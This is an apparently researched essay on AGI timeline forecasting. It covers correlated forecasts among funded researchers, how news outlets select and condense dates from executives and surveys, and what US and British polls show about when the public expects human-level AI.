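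The history of *AI 2027* fits this description fairly well. Its August update says that Kokotajlo lengthened one of his key estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, to which Coefficient is giving more than $70 million. Kokotajlo also once adapted a spreadsheet by Cotra, who later moved to METR. A METR report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November. The project also counts company researchers' predictions as weak evidence, and the introduction to *AI 2027* cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A reader who sees similar dates from all these people may count the same opinion several times.

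Statisticians have a simple way to show how much this matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasts:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the 59 safety leaders' answers had a correlation of 0.5, a made-up figure for illustration, they would be worth about two independent answers (59 / 30). With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth nearly nine. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even a modest one makes 59 similar answers much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones.

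The effective altruist community isn't completely closed to opposing views and outside evidence. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, has paid for LEAP and AI Impacts, whose participants gave much later dates than the funder's own leaders do. It also published Roodman's criticism of Cotra. The AI Futures Project pays people who find mistakes in its work and responds to outside evidence, such as company revenue and the performance of new models. All specialists learn from a limited group of colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues' account of how beliefs about timelines spread can't show that those beliefs are false.

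People inside the movement disagree and sometimes bet money on their views. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet only makes sense if he gives *AI 2027* less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the earlier scenario's accuracy. Lifland discounted his colleagues' dates in 2021, when his own median was 2060. He assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines or had entered the field because they held them. By July 2022 he had moved his median to 2050, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests. Social influence can't explain that change, though he thinks it contributed to a later one.

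### How the sums compare with industry's

The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give a total of about $1.8 billion in 2026, though this figure includes some double counting. More than half was to come from Coefficient. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so EA and industry money aren't fully separate. Most of the total pays for research and training. The grants described above for forecasting, policy, journalism, videos and explainers come to about $47 million over several years, not counting Epoch AI.

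AI companies spend far more on getting the public's attention. According to press reports, OpenAI spent about $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as those grants combined. Lobbying budgets are smaller. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the US government, on all subjects, and OpenAI spent less than $2 million. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

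EA funders spend less than the industry, but a much larger share of their money goes to people whose job is to think and write about when AGI will come. An advertisement for ChatGPT doesn't usually mention a date for AGI, and a lobbyist who opposes a safety bill may prefer legislators to think AGI is far away. Spreading a timeline can also be inexpensive. Three full-time authors, a student working part-time and a blogger who worked unpaid produced the best-known forecast of the past two years.

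## Whose forecasts do the news media report?

Reporters and editors usually decide which forecasts reach a wide audience. Researchers who count the sources quoted in AI news find that reporters quote people from companies more than any other outside group. But nobody seems to have counted how often the press gives dates for AGI.

### Who gets quoted

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. The institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that 12% mentioned Elon Musk. It also describes 33% of articles as "based on industry sources", mostly chief executives and other senior managers,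 but the 33% is probably a share of sources, as in the summary of the study itself, *An Industry-Led Debate*. A 2019 follow-up from the institute put academics at about 17% of sources, which matches the press release's remark that industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones.

The follow-up counted news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a handful of famous scholars got most of the attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) puts the top ten's share at 70%. Quoting academics more often would therefore not necessarily give readers a broader range of academic opinion.

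*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven trained coders marked each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles and noted who offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding journalists, business people supplied about 36% and scientists 31%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with software, politicians ranked first with almost a third of all voices, but the software counted anyone who appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were giving an opinion. The human coders' figures are therefore the better guide to who was speaking.

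An article's tone correlates with its choice of sources. For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had three graduate students code 208 articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems. Articles that cited only people with a stake were also almost four times as likely to describe a better future as articles that cited only others. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter covering a product launch will probably call the manufacturer and write something positive anyway.

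The highest figure for industry comes from *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), which found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that experts from outside the industry usually appeared as sceptics. She doesn't give the number of articles. Some were about company business, such as a lawsuit brought by the social network X, and company people would be prominent in any newspaper's coverage of such stories.

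| Study | Outlets and period | What the percentages count | Industry | Academics and other experts |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reuters Institute | Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Sources | 33% | About 17% (academics) |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI, leaving out journalists' own | 36% | 31% (scientists) |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles citing at least one such person | 75% | 64% (experts outside companies) |
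| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |

Industry comes first in all four studies, and scientists come close behind in two. These figures can't show a trend, since each study counts something different.

Some AI companies get much more news coverage than others. In 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. The popularity of ChatGPT, which appeared in 36% of all the articles, is a more likely explanation than early forecasts. Amodei had named 2026, so Anthropic should have received more coverage if an early date were enough to attract reporters. Carma, which sells media monitoring, counted mentions of companies, not forecasts.

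### How often AGI comes up

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. AGI appeared in 15 articles before the launch and 100 after, more than six times as many. Coverage of AI as a whole grew just as fast, so the share of AI articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%.

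Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described. References to leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of labels, and the share of warnings tripled. They interpret the increase in references to leaders as a sign that industry and government leaders had gained influence over the debate, although they did not check who was speaking. Their data ends in May 2023. The 1.9% figure may be far too low for 2026, now that several company leaders talk about superintelligence as already here or imminent.

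None of these studies recorded predicted dates. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* comes closer by sorting 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 partly by how they frame time. To measure how the news covers timelines, coders would have to record who gave each date, for which milestone and with what probability, and whether it made the headline. They could then compare these dates with those that forecasters in general give. Adamczewski's small check of articles about the AI Impacts survey is the closest anyone has come so far. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the voices of a few technology leaders and prominent scientists are "amplified", but this was a reason for their survey, not a result of it.

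### How an early date reaches the headline

*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of British news, identifies two ways in which the press influences expectations about AI, its choice of sources and its comparisons with something familiar. To cover a forecast, a reporter needs a reason to write about AGI that day. A chief executive's speech provides one. So does a survey, but large surveys of researchers come out only every year or two. A forecaster who never changes their mind gives reporters little new to write about. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2011 Legg was already giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. When Kokotajlo moved his dates later, eWeek covered the change in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. The demand for something new can therefore lead reporters to cover late dates as well as early ones.

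The reporter then has to fit the forecast into a sentence. "Musk expects AI to be smarter than any person by the end of next year" is easy to write and understand. The LEAP experts' conditional forecast is much harder to condense, and a reporter who shortens it to "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century.

Quotations also lose their caveats. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted the first half of that sentence and left out the second. The first half was enough to represent Amodei's side of the argument. Enthusiasm for short timelines doesn't explain the cut, since the article is mostly about researchers who doubt the executives.

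Finally, an editor writes the headline, and an early date is more surprising than a late one. Phrases such as "as early as" let the editor use the earliest date anyone has given without saying how likely it is. This becomes easier as more people make predictions. Suppose each public forecaster has a 5% chance, independently of the others, of naming a date within the next two years. The chance that at least one of n forecasters does so is:

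1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each forecaster independently has a 5% chance of publishing an alarmingly early date for AGI in a given week, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 10 forecasters and 92% with 50. Editors who follow many forecasters can therefore find an alarming date almost any week, even if the typical forecast never changes.

A headline written as a question can name a date without a forecast to support it. The Week ran *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* after *AI 2027* came out, although the catastrophe in that scenario happens in 2030.

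Readers who see only the headline may also get the wrong idea of who made the prediction. In September 2026 a television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried a national story by Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The summary attributes the claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", but the headline calls them "researchers", which sounds more independent. The grim tone may partly reflect North American reporting habits. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that the region's news about AI draws more cautionary lessons than news elsewhere, but that much of the difference goes away after allowing for its more negative reporting in general.

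### Two articles about the same survey

In early 2025, the science news site Live Science reported on about 8,600 predictions compiled by AIMultiple, a technology research company. The article's headline began *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* and ended "but not all scientists agree". According to Live Science, the predictions date from 2009 to 2023 and come from entrepreneurs as well as scientists. AIMultiple also averaged ten surveys of researchers and got a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2061.

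None of those averages is 2026. The article attributes that date to Amodei, whose essay appeared in October 2024, after the period the collection covers. The headline of an article about thousands of predictions therefore uses one executive's earliest date. The subheading adds that scientists "generally say it will come before 2040", which contradicts the article's own figures, in which 2040 is the earliest year for a 50% chance.

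The article also mentions a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists that "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". This is the AI Impacts survey, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives a rough chance for 2040:

10% + (2040 − 2027) / (2047 − 2027) × 40% = 36%

The survey's curve isn't straight, so the real figure may be a little higher, but it must be below 50%. Researchers thought HLMI would probably not have arrived by the date that the article gave as the latest possible. The mistake may have come from the one question format that produced a 50% chance by 2040, but even then, "at the latest" treats a 50% chance as a certainty.

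The second article, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, from the business news site PYMNTS, reported the survey's numbers correctly but got the year wrong. AI Impacts collected the answers in October 2023, two years before the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the study. The article said researchers had released the survey "this month" and didn't mention 2023. It called the 13-year change in the forecast since 2022 a "dramatic shift" in expert opinion, so a reader would naturally assume that the change had continued up to the autumn of 2025.

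Leaving out the survey's year can make researchers' timelines look either shorter or longer than they were. Respondents who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 were looking four years ahead, but a reader in October 2025 would think they were looking two years ahead. The same reader would also assume that researchers had considered AI progress since 2023 when they gave the 2047 date. If their timelines had shortened again in the meantime, the article made them seem more sceptical than they were.

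PYMNTS gave both 2047 and the much later 2116 for full automation of labour, which few articles do. It explained the gap as a lag between "technical feasibility and societal transformation". That can't be right, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

An editor could write very different headlines from this one survey without misquoting a number. The headlines below are invented.

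| Survey result | Possible headline |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 | AI could beat people at everything as early as 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Experts give human-level AI an even chance by 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116 | AI won't be able to do every job until next century, researchers predict |

### Podcasts, newsletters and social media

Company leaders can often publish a forecast without going through a reporter. Of the eight leaders whose predictions were compared earlier, only Hassabis and Nadella gave theirs to news organisations. The others used their own websites, a company conference, a podcast or, in Musk's case, a live interview on X, which he controls. Eight famous examples aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the press often gets involved only after forecasts are public, when it decides which ones to repeat.

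A long podcast gives a forecaster time to define terms and explain doubts. When Legg repeated his forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, he gave it as a probability. A good interviewer can also ask harder questions than a reporter who needs a single quotation. But a podcast doesn't have to include anyone who disagrees, and many more people may see a short clip on social media than hear the full conversation.

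Some forecasters use newsletters to check their own record. In October 2026 Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, revisited his March 2025 article, which had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers had accused him of falling for executives' hype. Todd compared the article's predictions for the end of 2026 with what had happened and concluded that progress had been faster than he predicted. Newspapers rarely go back to a prediction they printed 18 months earlier. Marcus, a sceptic, used his newsletter to reprint Musk's old predictions next to Musk's new ones.

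The content analyses above cover newspapers and news websites, so they miss the places where many forecasts first appear. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and Washington Post.

### Sceptical reporting and the case for quoting executives

Reporters have often been less excited about AI than their critics suggest. In the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises, and most articles contained neither. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Grand promises usually took up one or two sentences and were connected with someone developing the product. The study's coverage ends five months before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how reporters reacted to the boom that followed.

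João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied part of that boom, from June 2020 to September 2023, in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. They found less hype than they expected from earlier criticism, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. More often, the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this still served the interests of large technology companies, because journalists could have given more space to people who oppose the technology. This framing also matters for timelines, because readers who are told that AGI is "a matter of when, not if", as Live Science put it, are left to consider only the date.

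Some outlets have put the skeptics first. Barfield's article, which Fortune also published, opens by saying that many researchers see the executives' claims as "marketing spin". It quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who thinks companies talk about danger to make people dependent on them. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) called predictions of AGI in the very near future "at least partly hype" to attract investors, but warned readers to prepare for big changes anyway.

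Sceptical articles can also misreport forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that LEAP's experts gave rapid progress by 2030 "only a 23% chance". Gizmodo is hardly to blame, since it repeated a mistake that titotal had found in the Forecasting Research Institute's own report. But even if the figure were correct, a 23% chance of such enormous changes within about five years would be a poor reason for reassurance.

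Financial reporters have raised another kind of doubt. In the second half of 2025, many newspapers asked whether investment in AI was a bubble, and Altman added to the coverage by telling reporters in August that investors were overexcited. But these stories are about prices, and not necessarily about AGI. Railways changed Britain even though investors in them lost fortunes in the 1840s.

Reporters also have a good reason to quote executives, who decide what to build, how much to spend and when to release it. OpenAI will make different choices if Altman expects superintelligence within a few years than if he expects it in 2060, so readers should know what he expects even if he is wrong. A story about a company's new model ought to quote the company, so a high share of industry quotations isn't necessarily a sign of bias. It is a problem when a reporter uses an executive's plan as the only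 estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, offered Barfield a less suspicious explanation for the gap between executives and academics: people who think today's methods are very powerful are more likely to work for the companies that use them. He also thinks early dates deserve attention even if they turn out to be too optimistic, just as a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030 would justify some planning. Todd's review of recent forecasts gives another reason to listen to executives. It found that company leaders' forecasts had been only slightly too early, while almost everyone else's had been too late.

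### "As soon as next year"

By November 2026, the earliest dates forecast in the news were for superintelligence. Defense One, which covers the US military, published Croxton's article on 19 November. The headline begins with the quotation "I was seriously wrong" and then cites experts saying superintelligence could come as early as 2027. Defense One's sister site Nextgov, which covers technology in the federal government, republished the article with the summary line "AI is speeding up research, potentially creating a runaway loop".

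The headline includes a change of mind, a date and the word "experts", but it gives no probability and doesn't identify the experts' employers. "May arrive as soon as" would be true whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%. More than a year and a half earlier, the Live Science headline had also put its milestone one year away. That similarity is a poor reason to dismiss the newer headline, because the milestone had moved from AGI to superintelligence and the forecasts behind such headlines no longer came only from executives. The *AI 2027* forecasters had also moved their dates earlier that month.

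## When does the public expect AGI?

Many people who see headlines about AGI arriving next year already expected it soon. Since 2018, typical answers in polls that ask for a date or a probability have put human-level AI two to fifteen years away. But people are much more cautious when pollsters ask about particular jobs and tasks, and the public expects slower progress than experts do on one technical milestone.

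Most polls about AI measure feelings, which are a poor guide to when people expect AGI. In a poll of 1,099 American adults in the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A person can have that fear whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2090. YouGov also asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people eventually. Ten per cent said it already was, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% weren't sure. That question is more relevant to timelines, but it didn't ask when people expected this to happen.

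### Short timelines before ChatGPT

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They took the term from the AI Impacts surveys but gave it a less demanding definition, under which machines had to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person. The median estimates were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their January 2019 report from the Center for the Governance of AI.

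AI researchers had been far more cautious two years earlier, when their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2061. Zhang and Dafoe fitted curves to the public's answers in the same way and got 2026. They also cite a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave the same chance by 2039.

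The easier definition could explain some of the 35 years. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large to explain this way, and pointed to a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Its respondents gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. Zhang and Dafoe describe the pilot as using the researchers' definition, but the wording they quote only requires computers to have "the intelligence of an average human being". This is much easier than beating human workers at every task, so the pilot couldn't show whether the public would have given later dates under the harder definition.

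The gap between the public's and researchers' expectations may be larger than the survey shows. Zhang and Dafoe asked only how likely AGI was by certain years, and researchers give later dates when asked this way. If the public does too, asking for the year by which AGI reaches a given probability would have produced an even earlier public date.

The 195 people in the sample with a degree in computer science or engineering were a little more doubtful about high-level machine intelligence, especially in the long run. Their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2028 and 73% by 2068, compared with 54% and 88% for everyone else. They still expected it decades before the researchers did.

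OpenAI released ChatGPT four years after this survey, so neither ChatGPT nor the company predictions that followed it can have caused Americans to give early dates in 2018. Older predictions and decades of films might have done so.

### Two years, five years or the 2030s

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI and other non-human minds, ran a nationally representative US survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) in 2021 and 2023. *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises the results. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent after ChatGPT came out expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

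These medians are strange because many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. The medians for human-level AI and superintelligence also fall in the same year. A few forecasters expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI within months, but it seems unlikely that half the public had considered this. Respondents probably guessed what the unfamiliar terms meant, then guessed a small round number of years.

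Public First, a British consultancy, avoids technical terms by asking when someone will develop an AI "as smart as a human". Its US report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), found that 55% of Americans expected this by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. About half thought an AI with at least ten times human intelligence would arrive by the 2040s.

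But 28% of Americans thought an AI as smart as a human already existed. They presumably make up about half of the 55%, which leaves only about 27% of the public predicting that it would arrive between 2024 and the end of the 2030s. The belief that it already exists has some basis, since a chatbot can write a better essay on most subjects than most people can. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 30% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average college professor and 29% said it was worse.

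How a pollster summarises such answers can move the apparent date by a decade. In its earlier US poll, Public First reported that respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, and the same 28% thought it had already happened. This sounds much sooner than "55% by the end of the 2030s", but nearly identical answers could produce both summaries, as this invented breakdown shows.

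| Answer | Share of all respondents |
|---|---:|
| It already exists | 28% |
| By the end of 2029 | 14% |
| In the 2030s | 14% |
| Later, or never | 24% |
| Don't know | 20% |

In this example, 56% of all respondents expect human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Excluding those who don't know, 42 of the remaining 80 choose a date before 2030, so the median falls in the 2020s. In Britain, Public First found that the average respondent expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039. That is one answer range later than in the United States, but the ranges are so wide that the difference could be anything from about a year to well over a decade.

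In the autumn of 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Expert-level AI would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, while superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks.

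These surveys each described a different milestone, so the drop from about ten years in 2018 to two in 2025 may not mean that public timelines shrank. Questions that pollsters have repeated give mixed results. Public First's figure barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The Sentience Institute found that Americans expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, with a median of five years, but sentience means having feelings or experiences, which AGI may not need.

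### Later dates for particular tasks

The public's forecasts look much more conservative in the LEAP survey. In the wave that ended in May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

For the near future, the three groups almost agreed. When they forecast the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, the public's median was 3 hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the public expected the time horizon to double in about eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 then takes:

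log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 1.4 doublings

If these take from the end of 2026 until 2037, each doubling lasts about seven years. The same calculation gives roughly two and a half to three years for the experts and 10 to 20 months for the superforecasters. All three groups' answers imply a slowdown, but only the public's imply that progress will almost stop. Each figure is a median from a separate question, so few individuals may expect such a sudden change. People may have started from the 1.5-hour result when they answered the first question, then picked a year for the second without working out what it implied.

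The same wave included the question about AGI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives dates only for experts and superforecasters. The public's late date for software tasks can't be used as its date for AGI, because someone may expect AI to be "as smart as a human" long before it can reliably finish a day's programming, or the reverse.

YouGov's spring poll covered a much wider range of work. Each respondent saw 15 of 22 professional tasks and compared AI with professionals at each one, now and in ten years. The table combines the responses "about equal", "somewhat better" and "much better".

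| Task | AI at least equals professionals now | AI will at least equal professionals in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

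Americans as a group expect hardly any change in ten years. Driving had the largest increase of the 22 tasks, at 12 percentage points, and many others rose by less than the poll's margin of error.

These answers limit how many people can consistently expect AGI by 2036. Only 25% think AI will match professionals at complex ethical decisions, so at most 25% can consistently expect it to match them at every task on the list. Some people may believe that no machine could ever make a truly ethical decision. But even without ethics, court cases, therapy and stand-up comedy, the limit would be about one third, because only 33% expect AI to run a business as well as professionals do. About a fifth of respondents were unsure about each of these tasks.

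YouGov's result seems inconsistent with the Future of Life Institute's poll six months earlier. In that poll, Bryson Gillette's description of expert-level AI included managing corporate strategy and carrying out business plans over several years without human help. Half the respondents expected such a system within two years, but only a third of YouGov's respondents expected AI to be as good as professionals at running a business within ten years. Most likely, people judged expert-level AI by its general description, or by the items that sounded most like ChatGPT, and didn't check every item. AI researchers are similarly inconsistent when they predict that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every job.

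LEAP also shows a small sign of this pattern. In its first wave, the public's average answer for the scenario of rapid progress by 2030 was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%. As titotal pointed out, these numbers are forecasts of the panel's verdict, but they still suggest that the public doesn't always expect slower progress than experts do, even when both groups answer the same survey.

General questions don't always elicit bolder forecasts from the public, though. In the 2026 wave, the public's average rating for AI in 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological importance was 7.25, a little above credit cards. That was barely higher than the 7.18 of nine months before and well below the experts' 8.06. People may therefore expect human-level AI soon without expecting it to change the world very much, perhaps because they already count chatbots as nearly human.

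### How a question can produce an early date

Answer choices can pull people towards the near future. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the options in the poll for the Future of Life Institute. Apart from "never" and "not sure", people could say that the technology was already here or pick one of five future periods, with breaks at 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Four of the six answers that place AI in time fall within ten years. If people with no opinion spread themselves evenly across these six, the results would be:

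| Choice of answers | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The six that Bryson Gillette offered | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| An invented set of five: up to 10 years, 11–25, 26–50, 51–100, more than 100 | – | – | 20% |

Pure guessing would produce a share close to the 49% who expected superhuman AI within five years. The match isn't exact, because the share was higher among people who gave a date instead of choosing "never" or "not sure". Guessing can't explain the 49% who expected expert-level AI within two years, since it would produce only 33%. But the options can also influence respondents who aren't guessing at random. A person who sees that 20 years is near the far end of the list may conclude that sensible people expect AGI sooner than that.

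The descriptions could have affected the answers too. Respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it "potentially within months or even weeks". Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. But reading about famous companies racing to build expert-level AI may still make it sound close to completion.

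Organisations with a strong interest in advanced AI have sponsored or run several of the polls that ask when AGI will arrive. Zhang and Dafoe worked at a centre within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk and had close ties to EA. The Sentience Institute and the Future of Life Institute also want governments to take advanced AI seriously. The public has therefore mostly answered questions written by people who already think AGI's arrival is worth predicting, though this doesn't mean these organisations distorted their results.

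When a survey asks for a probability, people with no idea often answer "50%", meaning "it might or might not happen". If 51 out of 100 respondents do this, the median is 50% whatever the other 49 think. The median of 54% that Zhang and Dafoe reported for 2028 is suspiciously close to that. Their respondents did understand that the chance should rise over time, since the median rose to 70% and then 88% for later dates. But someone who starts near 50% because they have no idea, and then raises the number for each later date, will seem to have a short timeline for almost any invention. Asking the same people about nuclear fusion or a settlement on Mars would help to show how much of the result was specific to AI.

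Medians are unstable when people answer in round numbers of years. Suppose 30 out of 100 people say two years, 21 say five and 49 say ten. The median is five years. If two of the people who said five say ten instead, the median becomes ten. The answers behind the AIMS medians of two and five years could therefore vary widely, and a later survey might produce a very different median after only a small change in opinion.

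Many people also know little about the subject. In Public First's 2024 poll, only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, and 44% didn't know that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. Respondents tended to think AI was good at mathematics and poor at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues considered almost the reverse of the truth at the time. More than 40% also thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. No definition that researchers or forecasters have used in the surveys includes that condition, so anyone who applies it will probably give a later date for AGI.

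However, the people who knew least about AI were also the least likely to expect it ever to reach an expert level. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 86% thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those with low scores. The question didn't ask for a date.

LEAP avoids several of these problems by defining its milestones precisely and asking people to forecast regularly. Most of its roughly 1,400 members of the public were unusually active participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education but not for an interest in forecasting. These people may think about the questions more carefully than a typical person, which would make their answers better forecasts but possibly a worse guide to what everyone else believes.

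### The public beside researchers, superforecasters and executives

No one has surveyed all four groups with the same question about when they expect AGI. The table lists the closest questions and their main differences. Unless otherwise noted, a year is a median or the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and a dash means there is no close match.

| Milestone | Public | Researchers or other experts | Superforecasters | Company leaders | Mismatches |
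|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, before ChatGPT | 2026, from the Center for the Governance of AI | 2061, from AI Impacts | – | – | Researchers answered two years earlier and had a harder definition, which covered every task |
| Human-level AI, as people saw it in 2023 | 2028, from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | 2047, from AI Impacts | – | Legg: 2028 | The public guessed a number of years, while the others gave probabilities. Researchers had the hardest definition. Legg is one person and was dating AGI |
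| AGI or expert-level AI, 2025–26 | 49% expect it by autumn 2027, from the Future of Life Institute | 2050, from LEAP | 2047, from LEAP | Hassabis: about a 50% chance by the end of the decade | The public chose from a list, and its milestone had no cost limit. LEAP's dates assume the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Hassabis is one person with his own definition |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability | 2037, from LEAP | 2030, from LEAP | 2028, from LEAP | – | The question was the same for all three groups, but the public sample is unusually engaged and the experts aren't all AI researchers |

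In the first three rows, the public's date is roughly 20 to 35 years earlier than the researchers' or experts'. It also matches Legg's date in the second row and is earlier than Hassabis's in the third. In the fourth row, the public's date is the later one. That row is the fairest comparison between the public and the experts, since it is the only one in which the public answered the same question as the other groups. But it is the least informative about AGI because it concerns only programming.

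Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect AGI later than the public does but earlier than LEAP's experts. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Their date had moved sharply earlier over a long period, but this forecast was two years later than the one they had made a year before.

### Is AI moving faster than people expected?

In March 2026, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults, which avoids the bias of online panels towards people who are comfortable with technology. Public First had found the same share who said faster in 2024, up from a little over 40% in 2023.

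These answers don't show when people expect AGI. Someone who has moved their forecast from 2080 to 2060 and someone who has moved theirs from 2032 to 2028 can both say that AI is moving faster than they expected, although their forecasts are 32 years apart. People may also misremember what they used to expect.

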